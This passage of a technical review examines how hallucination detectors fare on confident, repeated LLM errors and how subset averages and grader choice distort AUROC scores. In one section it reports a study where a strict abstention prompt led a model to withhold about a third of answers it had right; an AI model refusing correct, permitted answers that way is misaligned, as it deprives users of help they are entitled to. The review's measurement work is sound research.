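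A likely reason is that the model predicts its answer from text that now includes its own reasoning. Once it has written three sentences in favour of the Arctic fox, it gives "Arctic fox" a very high probability as the answer, whether or not those sentences are true. The prompt may then leave fewer errors for the cutoff to catch, but those that remain look more certain.

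## What happens to errors that repeat across samples or rephrasings?

Simhi and colleagues looked for high-certainty errors only among questions the model could answer. Other researchers have dropped that condition and sorted errors by whether they repeat. Some ask a model the same question many times and check whether the same wrong answer recurs. Others reword the question and check whether the right answer ever appears.

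The two tests can give different results for the same error. A model might answer "Arctic fox" in every sample under one wording but correctly answer "polar bear" under another. Or it might name a different wrong animal each time and never answer "polar bear", whatever the wording.

### The same wrong answer in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample. They take the greedy answer and draw 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. A program then uses the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy to check whether all 16 mean the same thing. If even one differs in meaning, the error counts as inconsistent.

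They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of their errors.

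The number of self-consistent errors could stay level even if a larger model corrects some of those a small model makes. If the larger model's answers vary less in general, an error that the small model gave in 13 of 16 samples might appear in all 16. Such errors would replace the corrected ones in the total.

The measured rate of these errors depends heavily on how a study counts them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. This figure is probably an undercount because it excludes cases where the model repeated the same mistake in different words. The paper proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are unsure, so that their uncertainty shows up as disagreement between samples.

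Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found much higher figures in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They used seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.4, and usually sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. For 39 to 99 percent of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers were grouped as having the same meaning.

The 99 percent, which comes from a set of financial summaries, is probably inflated. The program that grouped the answers compared their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and two long summaries that differ in one figure have very similar embeddings. On these summaries with GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, while a score based on degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups reached 0.750, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

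### How well do detectors find them?

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each model and dataset, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of right answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. A second language model graded the answers, and its grades differed from a human's on one of 300 answers.

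The study compared four types of detector. The first averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second, P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the meaning varies across ten sampled answers. The fourth is a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's activations at the last token as input.

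The table gives AUROC for each, averaged from Tan and colleagues' published scores over the four models and two datasets.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, same dataset for training and testing | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, different datasets for training and testing | 0.89 | 0.75 |

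Semantic entropy went from the best of the three untrained detectors to slightly worse than guessing. This was almost inevitable, because an error that has the same meaning in every sample has an entropy of zero, and a correct answer can only match or exceed that. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so the best possible score is about 0.5. The 0.88 is also somewhat inflated, because that test set contains none of the errors that semantic entropy can't detect.

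On self-consistent errors, P(True) beat both token probability and semantic entropy in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. This partly conflicts with the CM-Score ranking, in which prompting methods came last.

The way the program reads the self-check may explain part of the difference. Self-reflection, as Simhi and colleagues used it, relies on the model's reply. If the model gives "true" a probability of 55 percent for one answer and 99 percent for another, it will normally reply "true" to both, and the reply won't show that the first is less certain. P(True) uses the probability itself, so it keeps this information. Like the program that Moon tested, P(True) combines a prompt with a certainty score, so its success can't clearly be credited to either confidence-based or prompt-based methods.

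The probe did best but still lost about ten points when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, and more when the datasets differed. The performance of the linear probe that Simhi and colleagues tested hardly dropped on CM errors. A plausible reason for the difference is that the model could answer all of their questions. Self-consistent errors also include falsehoods that a model has learned from its training text, and in those cases its activations may contain little sign of an error.

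### Delusions and second thoughts

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by confidence alone. It defines a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in its right answers on the same dataset. The definition doesn't test whether the model knows the right answer, so a delusion can be a slip or a falsehood the model learned.

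The share of errors that counted as delusions varied widely across five measures of confidence. Llama-3.1-8B got 28.8 percent of the TriviaQA questions wrong. Delusions made up 20 percent of those errors when confidence was measured by agreement among samples, 26 percent by token probability, 35 percent by P(True), and 62 and 69 percent by two versions of stated confidence.

The results by model size partly support Tan and colleagues. Measured by agreement, delusions rose from 5.8 percent of all TriviaQA answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 9.2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model made far fewer errors. In the Qwen family, they fell from 12.8 percent at 7 billion parameters to 10.4 percent at 72 billion. These comparisons are rough because the cutoff is different for each model.

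Xu and colleagues then tested self-reflection. They showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to look for anything misleading, incomplete or inaccurate, and to reply "I insist" only if the answer was completely accurate. Models were significantly more likely to insist on delusions than on their other errors. This agrees with the poor results of self-reflection on CM errors, which a different research group found using a different prompt.

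The comparison covers only errors, though, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would have overturned.

A model may approve its own mistake because it judges the answer with the same mistaken idea that produced it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply a concept across related prompts, including prompts to generate something and to evaluate it. In a medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. This is only an association, but we would expect it if consistent models repeat their errors when they check their answers.

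Permission to abstain also worked less well on delusions than on other errors. Xu and colleagues wrote six prompts that ranged from a mild allowance for "I don't know" to an order to refuse at the slightest doubt. With the most lenient prompt, Llama declined 2.4 percent of the TriviaQA questions it had answered with delusions and 10.5 percent of those it had answered with other errors. With the strictest prompt, it declined 40.3 and 69.7 percent, respectively.

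The strictest prompt made the model withhold many right answers along with its errors. The model declined 42.3 percent of all questions. Its errors account for less than half of those refusals, so it must also have declined roughly a third of the questions it had answered correctly. It was only slightly more likely to withhold a delusion than a right answer.

### Can another model or a document catch them?

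Even when a model repeats an error across samples and after reconsidering its answer, another model might not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this in what they call a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. One probe reads the first model's activations and another reads the verifier's. Each gives a suspicion score, and the program combines them:

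score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe)

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that worked best on separate validation data. The second probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were tested on a different dataset.

Some of this gain probably comes from the verifier's greater factual knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama-3.1-70B as verifier raised this to 0.879, with a weight of 0.85 on the verifier. With Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best weight was 1, so the smaller model's activations added nothing. Someone who can run a model of that size might do better using it to answer the question directly.

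Small verifiers are better evidence that a second perspective helps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, although its own probe scored 0.813, slightly worse than the original probe.

A second model helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, especially if both are accurate overall. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

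This is consistent with the 9.6 percent because the two figures cover different questions. The 9.6 percent is a share of all the questions on which Qwen repeated an error, including those that Llama answered correctly, while the agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. Leaderboard questions are also often multiple-choice, which leaves few wrong answers to choose from, whereas a model answering freely about Greenland could name any animal.

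Xu and colleagues tried the simplest form of cross-checking, a vote. Three other models answered the same question, and the program discarded the first model's answer if too few agreed with it. These were the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

| Rule | Delusions, share of all questions | Other errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 7.3% | 21.5% | 69.3% |
| At least one other model agrees | 4.3% | 7.6% | 58.8% |
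| At least two agree | 2.8% | 3.5% | 47.2% |
| All three agree | 1.2% | 1.5% | 31.1% |

Requiring one vote removed about two-thirds of the ordinary errors but only 41 percent of the delusions. The strictest rule removed over 80 percent of the delusions, but it also removed more than half of the right answers.

Adding documents to the prompt worked much better. Giving the same model 20 relevant passages with each question raised its accuracy to 88.2 percent. Delusions fell by 65 percent and other errors by 68 percent, so the model's high confidence made delusions only slightly harder to correct with evidence. Retrieval is neither a confidence-based nor a prompt-based method, since it adds facts instead of measuring certainty or changing the instructions. But its success suggests that many of these errors persist because nothing in the prompt contradicts them.

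### The same question in other words

Kim and colleagues test whether an error survives rewording. They call this re-elicitation. For each question that a model gets wrong, they try up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, along with three instructions that ask for a short answer and five decoding settings. If every paraphrase goes with every instruction and setting, that makes 450 attempts. The question then gets one of three labels:

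- It is a semantic illusion (SI) if at least one attempt gives the right answer.
- It is expressed uncertainty (UNK) if no attempt gives the right answer and at least one expresses doubt.
- It is a confabulation (CF) if no attempt gives the right answer and none expresses doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false memories that fill a gap. Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that vary between samples, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers would call a persistent error.

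Kim and colleagues' definition of confabulation includes wrong answers that change each time. A model that answers "Arctic fox", then "musk ox", then "walrus", without hedging, is confabulating, and it would also have high semantic entropy. By "confident" errors, they mean errors without any stated doubt, so the model's token probabilities may be low.

The researchers ran 14 published detection and mitigation methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They gave the methods only the original question. They labelled the errors twice, and the second time they added an instruction that ends "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table shows the share of each label and the average results of the seven methods that use uncertainty.

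| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers, without "I don't know" | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of wrong answers, with "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, without | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, with | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, without | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Flagged errors corrected, with | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

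Confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent with a single line of instructions, but a question leaves that category if the model expresses doubt in just one reply, even if it asserts a falsehood in every other attempt. The figures therefore show that models can express doubt about most of these questions, but not how often a model would do so for someone who asked once.

The share of missed confabulations rose from 34 to 50 percent because allowing "I don't know" changed the labels. Errors on questions where the model sometimes gave that answer moved to another category, leaving only those where it never did in any attempt. The detectors themselves didn't get worse, since their inputs never included the instruction allowing "I don't know."

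The published averages fit this explanation well. The detectors missed 34.2 percent of the original confabulations and 50.4 percent of the few that remained, which implies that they missed about 32 percent of those that moved. That is close to the 30.8 percent they missed in the enlarged uncertainty category.

Kim and colleagues conclude that these detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, because the detectors missed it least often and gave it the highest average suspicion scores. Readers hardly need a detector to spot an answer that says "I don't know", so a method could score well on a test with mixed error types by flagging errors where the model has already said it is unsure.

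### How firm are these results?

There is much stronger evidence that semantic illusions and confabulations differ in correction than that they differ in detection. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged and about 4 percent of the confabulations. This gap is several times the standard deviation across methods, which was between 7 and 8 points for both kinds of error.

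Detection results varied widely across the seven methods, with standard deviations of 25 to 34 points. Some detectors evidently caught most confabulations and others missed nearly all of them. With so few methods, the average of 50.4 percent has a standard error of about 13 points, almost as large as the 14.5-point gap between confabulations and semantic illusions. There were also few confabulations to measure, since at 4 percent of wrong answers they would number only 40 in a set of 1,000. Without the extra instruction, the detectors missed confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions.

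Confabulations are by definition errors that no tested prompt corrects, so we might expect prompting methods to fail on them. Kim and colleagues reply that they used the rephrasings only for labelling, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use rephrasing. This only partly answers the objection. A method that queries the same model again still draws on answers that hundreds of attempts have already shown to be wrong, so we learn very little from its failure to correct them.

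The results for external knowledge are more informative, because those methods add something the labelling did not include. They corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, while methods that work during or after generation corrected almost none. That is low compared with the 65 percent drop in delusions that Xu and colleagues got from retrieval, but the two rates have different denominators and cover different sets of errors. A question that a model still gets wrong after hundreds of attempts is probably about something obscure, and one of the external-knowledge methods edits the model's stored facts instead of fetching documents.

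Detectors that use the model's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations, which don't express uncertainty. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that use internal states found the most confabulations. Tan and colleagues likewise found that probes did best on self-consistent errors, so the findings partly agree even though the studies sort errors quite differently.

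### How much can a rephrasing prove?

One right answer is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. For the median semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' data, Gemma answered 17 percent of the question's variants correctly and Llama answered 13 percent correctly. Both rates are far below the six right answers out of six that Simhi and colleagues require.

Chance can also produce a semantic illusion. Suppose a model answers each paraphrase of a question by choosing at random among ten plausible answers, one of them correct. Over ten paraphrases, it has a 65 percent chance of being right at least once. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases don't give the answer away, but that doesn't rule out answers that are right by chance.

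The opposite mistake is also possible. A model with a 13 percent chance of answering each paraphrase correctly will get all of ten wrong about a quarter of the time, and the question could then be labeled a confabulation. More attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge. They found that the labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases, which shows that more paraphrases of the same sort would change little, though a different sort of prompt still might change the labels.

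*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the text that comes just before each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked them to complete it or answer a question about it. The study counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model, if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts.

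The same models couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when asked without the passage and without time to reason. The recall test was strict, with four questions per fact, two of them in the reverse direction. A model might correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig and still fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

When the models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but couldn't directly recall. In Kim and colleagues' test, three of the four instructions are to give only the answer, so the models have little chance to recover facts this way. Some of the confabulations in that test would probably become semantic illusions if the models could reason first or see the right context. A passage can also make a fact easier to guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude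 facts guessable from the text.

### Where the categories overlap

The studies use different tests, so one wrong answer can belong to several categories at once.

| Category | Same wrong answer in every sample? | Right answer under another prompt? | Evidence of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM error | Often, but not required | Yes, six times out of six | High probability or agreement |
| Self-consistent error | Yes | Not tested | Full agreement among 16 answers |
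| Delusion | Often, but not required | Not tested | Confidence above the average for right answers |
| Semantic illusion | Not required | Yes, at least once | None required |
| Confabulation | Not required | No | No stated doubt in any attempt |
| Expressed uncertainty | Not required | No | Stated doubt in at least one attempt |

If Llama answers "Arctic fox" in all 16 samples after the demand for accuracy, that is a self-consistent error and probably also a delusion. It is also a CM error, because Llama answered "polar bear" six times in a row to the plain prompt. Under re-elicitation, it would count as a semantic illusion too, as long as the tested prompts included one like the plain prompt.

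Most CM errors, though perhaps not all, would be semantic illusions for the same reason. The plain prompt contained three worked examples, and Kim and colleagues varied the wording, instructions and decoding but not the examples. Many CM questions might also never enter their data, because the researchers start with errors on the original question, and a model might well answer a CM question correctly when nothing precedes it.

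Semantic illusions are the easier type to correct, but prompting and certainty cutoffs both fail on CM errors, which are mostly semantic illusions. These two main results are compatible because CM errors are only the high-certainty part of a much larger category. Suppose 20 of 100 semantic illusions are high-certainty errors. A method that corrects 30 of the other 80 and none of these 20 corrects 30 percent overall, about the rate Kim and colleagues found.

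Asking a question in several ways and keeping the most common answer could fix some CM errors, because a model gets a CM question right every time under the plain prompt and wrong under certain others. The same method would tend to return the mistake on the typical semantic illusion, which a model gets wrong under most wordings and right under a few.

Even for CM errors, such a vote would work only if the prompts differed enough. CM errors often recur across prompts, so some would also win the vote.

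## How can a strong average hide a large failure?

In a hypothetical test, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, 160 are ordinary errors and 40 are high-certainty errors. A detection method flags 220 answers, and a program withholds those and releases the rest.

| Kind of answer | Number | Flagged | Released | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 80 | 720 | 10% |
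| Ordinary errors | 160 | 136 | 24 | 85% |
| High-certainty errors | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| All answers | 1,000 | 220 | 780 | 22% |

The method correctly classifies 860 of the 1,000 answers, an overall accuracy of 86 percent. It catches 140 of the 200 errors, a recall of 70 percent. But it catches only 10 percent of the high-certainty errors, the same rate at which it flags correct answers, so on those errors it does no better than flagging one answer in ten at random.

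The method still lowers the overall error rate, from 20 percent of all answers to 7.7 percent of the released ones (60 of 780). But high-certainty errors make up 60 percent of the remaining errors, up from 20 percent before filtering. They also become slightly more common among the answers people read, rising from 4.0 to 4.6 percent, because the program withholds 22 percent of all answers but only 10 percent of these errors. Anyone who trusts an answer more because it passed the filter is therefore more likely to be misled by one of these errors.

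Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. According to the paper, such differences can stay hidden because large subsets dominate measures such as accuracy, recall and AUROC.

### How subsets add up to an AUROC

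AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but it is still an average over subsets. If S is the suspicion score, it can be written as

AUROC = P(S_error > S_right) + ½ P(S_error = S_right)

Picking a random error is the same as first picking a subset, with a probability equal to its share of the errors, and then picking a random error from that subset. The right answer comes from the same pool either way. So if subset k makes up a share w_k of the errors, then

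AUROC = Σ w_k × AUROC_k

Suppose the method in the invented test has an AUROC of 0.92 on ordinary errors and 0.35 on high-certainty errors. Its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.806. Counting pairs gives the same result. The 160 ordinary errors and 800 right answers form 128,000 pairs, and the method correctly ranks 117,760 of them. It also correctly ranks 11,200 of the 32,000 pairs with a high-certainty error, for a total of 128,960 out of 160,000.

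A value as low as 0.35 is realistic. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, derive the same formula and report subset AUROCs from 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors. They asked four models each question three times and kept the questions where no answer contained the reference answer. An error counted as repeated if at least two of the three answers agreed, and as varied if all three differed. The detector's score was the amount of disagreement among the answers.

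Two of their models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over many steps. These are the results on PopQA, with Dream's overall AUROC calculated from the formula:

| Model | Repeated errors, share of all errors | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varied errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65.1% | 0.521 | 0.917 | 0.659 |
| Dream | 16.4% | 0.443 | 0.795 | 0.737 |

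The detector scored higher on LLaDA than on Dream for both kinds of error, yet its overall score is higher for Dream. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups of different sizes are combined. Most of Dream's errors are of the kind that is easier to detect, which more than offsets the detector's lower score on each kind.

An overall AUROC can therefore change even if the detector doesn't. If high-certainty errors made up only 5 percent of the errors in the invented test, the same method would score about 0.89. If a better model made half as many ordinary errors but still made 40 high-certainty ones, the score would fall to 0.73, and the detector would seem worse because the model had improved. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so something like this could happen in practice.

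The formula works only if every subset shares the same right answers, which isn't the case when a study pools two datasets that each have their own. Suppose a test combines 100 hard questions, 50 of them answered wrongly, with 100 easy ones, 10 of them answered wrongly. A detector gives every answer to a hard question a suspicion score of 0.8 and every answer to an easy one 0.2. Within each set, its AUROC is 0.5 because all the scores are tied. On the pooled test, its AUROC is 0.74, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones on either kind of question.

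*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) calls this kind of distortion the AUC paradox. It appeared in a set of mammograms where the cancer rate was 10.2 percent in one type of exam and 0.9 percent in another. The paper recommends measuring performance separately for each type.

### What a lower cutoff costs

The table compares three cutoffs for the invented test. The first row shows the original cutoff, and the other two rows are invented to fit the AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.35.

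| Right answers withheld | Ordinary errors caught | High-certainty errors caught | Answers released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 800 | 136 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 780 | 60 (7.7%) |
| 240 of 800 | 150 of 160 | 6 of 40 | 604 | 44 (7.3%) |
| 560 of 800 | 158 of 160 | 18 of 40 | 264 | 24 (9.1%) |

The original cutoff withholds 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones. The second withholds 16 more wrong answers and another 160 right ones. With the third, the program withholds almost three-quarters of all answers, and those it releases are wrong more often than before.

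An AUROC below 0.5 means that high-certainty errors tend to look less suspicious than right answers. Once the method has caught nearly all the ordinary errors, lowering the cutoff removes a larger share of the right answers than of the remaining errors, so the error rate rises among the answers that are left. No cutoff fixes this, so catching these errors requires a different score.

### When a bad subset score is misleading

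The 10 percent recall on high-certainty errors comes from only 40 cases. If another test produced 40 different errors of this kind, the method might catch two of them or eight. Wilson's formula gives a range of plausible values for the true rate, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The method caught 4 of the 40 high-certainty errors, which gives an interval of about 4 to 23 percent for its catch rate. It caught 136 of the 160 ordinary errors, which gives an interval of 79 to 90 percent. The method is clearly much worse on high-certainty errors, but the test is too small to show whether it is useless on them or catches them at twice the rate of random flagging. If it caught 40 of 400, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 13 percent, but a test would need about 10,000 answers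 to include that many high-certainty errors.

Real subsets are often this small. Dream's AUROC of 0.443 on repeated errors comes from about 20 questions, so the reversal between Dream and LLaDA might not appear in a larger sample. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) recommends testing each relevant subset separately and making each large enough for statistically meaningful results.

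The more subsets a researcher checks, the more likely it is that at least one will look bad by chance. Suppose a method catches 70 percent of every kind of error. In a random group of 40 errors, it will catch 55 percent or fewer about 3 percent of the time. If a researcher sorts errors by topic, length, date and so on into 20 separate groups of 40, the chance that at least one looks this bad is nearly half. The researcher could then report that the method is weak on, for example, questions about rivers, when it catches those errors as often as any others.

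Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the subset before looking at the results, or by checking a suspicious subset on new data. Simhi and colleagues had a reason to study high-certainty errors before they measured any method on them, so their result didn't come from this kind of search. Darshan and colleagues state that they didn't correct their secondary analyses for multiple comparisons. But their main gap has the same direction in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, which would be very unlikely by chance even though the combinations share questions.

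The way errors are grouped can also exaggerate a real weakness. Darshan and colleagues sorted errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures disagreement, so a large gap between the groups was nearly inevitable. The gap in AUROC was 0.35 to 0.46. With the same groups, it shrank to 0.13 to 0.29 when they measured how much the wording of the full responses varied, and to 0.08 to 0.26 when they measured how much the meaning varied.

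Even these scores came from the same three responses that had determined the groups. For LLaDA, the researchers therefore drew 18 responses to each of 50 questions per dataset, then used nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The average gap in the meaning-based score was 0.29 on TriviaQA, 0.08 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and 0.02 on PopQA. The weakness on repeated errors is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

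### Does the grader measure correctness?

The calculations so far have assumed that the labels are correct. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how detector scores change with the grader. They had instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer between 3,600 and 4,150 questions from each of three datasets. They then graded the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that many earlier studies used, and once with a judge model, GPT-4o mini.

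ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Following earlier work, Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 was at least 0.3. In one of their examples, the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813" and the model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of the answer's 12 words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/13, or about 0.15. Because this is below 0.3, the correct answer is counted as a hallucination.

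With a one-word reference, an answer of n words that contains the reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 when n is six or more. A short wrong answer can also pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" because half of the words match.

Without worked examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 39.0 percent of the Natural Questions correctly according to the judge model, but only 7.8 percent according to ROUGE-L. So most of the answers that only ROUGE-L counted as hallucinations were probably correct but wordy.

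Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to check the graders. They confirmed 74 percent of the answers that the judge model had marked as hallucinations, but only 40 percent of those marked by ROUGE-L. Janiak and colleagues chose many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so both scored lower than they would have on a random sample, but the judge still did clearly better than ROUGE-L.

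The next table shows how each detector's AUROC changed, averaged over the three datasets, again with no worked examples in the prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, adjusted for length. Eigenscore, effective rank and LogDet measure how spread out the model's activations are.

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
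| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Under ROUGE-L, answer length alone beat every detector for both models. This makes sense because ROUGE-L marks long answers as wrong whatever they contain. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which adds no information, raised one detector's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

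The largest drop in a detector's score was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, from 0.852 to 0.584. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a 45.9 percent drop, but that figure divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the starting score, the drop is 31 percent. Since 0.5 is chance, it may be more informative that the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

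The title overstates the problem somewhat. Three of the six detectors scored higher for Llama under the judge, though not all by a clear margin. Semantic entropy was fairly stable for both models and beat answer length by 7 to 12 points when the judge graded the answers. Kuhn and colleagues also graded with ROUGE-L, but their AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA probably wasn't an artefact of the grader, because Janiak and colleagues got 0.832 for Llama on the same dataset with the judge.

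*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) found ROUGE-L reliable in its own experiments, particularly for datasets with many accepted answers that are relatively short.

But ROUGE-L was too lenient with Mistral in the tests by Valjakka and colleagues, because they had tuned the cutoff to about 0.03 for Mistral's long answers. At that cutoff, an answer of up to 65 words counts as correct if it contains a one-word reference answer.

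### When the grader and the detector share a bias

Random grading mistakes are less harmful than systematic ones. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if a grader flips each label with probability p, the AUROC becomes

AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10 percent of the labels were flipped, an AUROC of 0.806 would fall to about 0.745, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the invented test, with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, it would fall further, to 0.70, because the answers labelled wrong would include 80 right answers and only 180 real errors. But every detector's score moves towards 0.5 in this way, so the detectors' ranking stays the same apart from noise.

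The ranking of detectors can change if the grader's mistakes are related to the detector's score. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove this in general and show that answer length causes it in practice. A detector based on the probability of the whole answer flags long answers as likely errors, and ROUGE-L marks them as wrong. This agreement raises the detector's measured performance, even though it has nothing to do with facts.

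One study tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders on four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length was competitive when graders measured word overlap or text similarity, but came last when the graders were judge models. This partly conflicts with Janiak and colleagues, who found that length beat three of six detectors for Llama and four of six for Mistral even with a judge model as the grader. The two studies compared length with different detectors, and some of Janiak and colleagues' detectors were weak.

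Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem. In tests on translation, summaries and maths with Llama 3.1 8B, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that whole-answer uncertainty rose with length, as expected. But perplexity and average token entropy, which both adjust for length, fell as answers got longer. The adjustment had replaced one bias with its opposite. They instead fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty u from the length L of an answer and keep only what the line doesn't explain:

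corrected u = u − (αL + β)

This would discard useful information on tasks where longer answers really are worse, such as their maths problems. For those tasks, they fit a second line that predicts quality from length and use it to add back the part of the trend that reflects real differences in quality.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that labels from a language model made detectors based on language models look better than they were. Such labels could also inflate the scores of self-reflection and P(True), because a model that judges its own answer may share misconceptions with the judge model that supplies the labels.

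Researchers can also make a score look better by choosing a favourable grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores across their datasets. The score based on an answer's least likely token ranked in the top three 12.5 percent of the time when they averaged over several judge models, and 50 percent of the time when they picked whichever grader gave it the best results. They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and instructions. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured score could reach 0.04, which is larger than many published improvements. Using four judges roughly halved it.

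A detector can also score well because the test reveals the answer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six popular test sets put the answer text in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a simple comparison of word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model, so a detector with a similar score there might only have picked up differences in wording. On RAGTruth, where models wrote their answers freely from supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

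### What a report should show

Many studies still emphasize one average. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, uses AUROC as its main measure. AUROC is reasonable for comparing methods on a fixed set of errors, but it doesn't show which errors a method misses.

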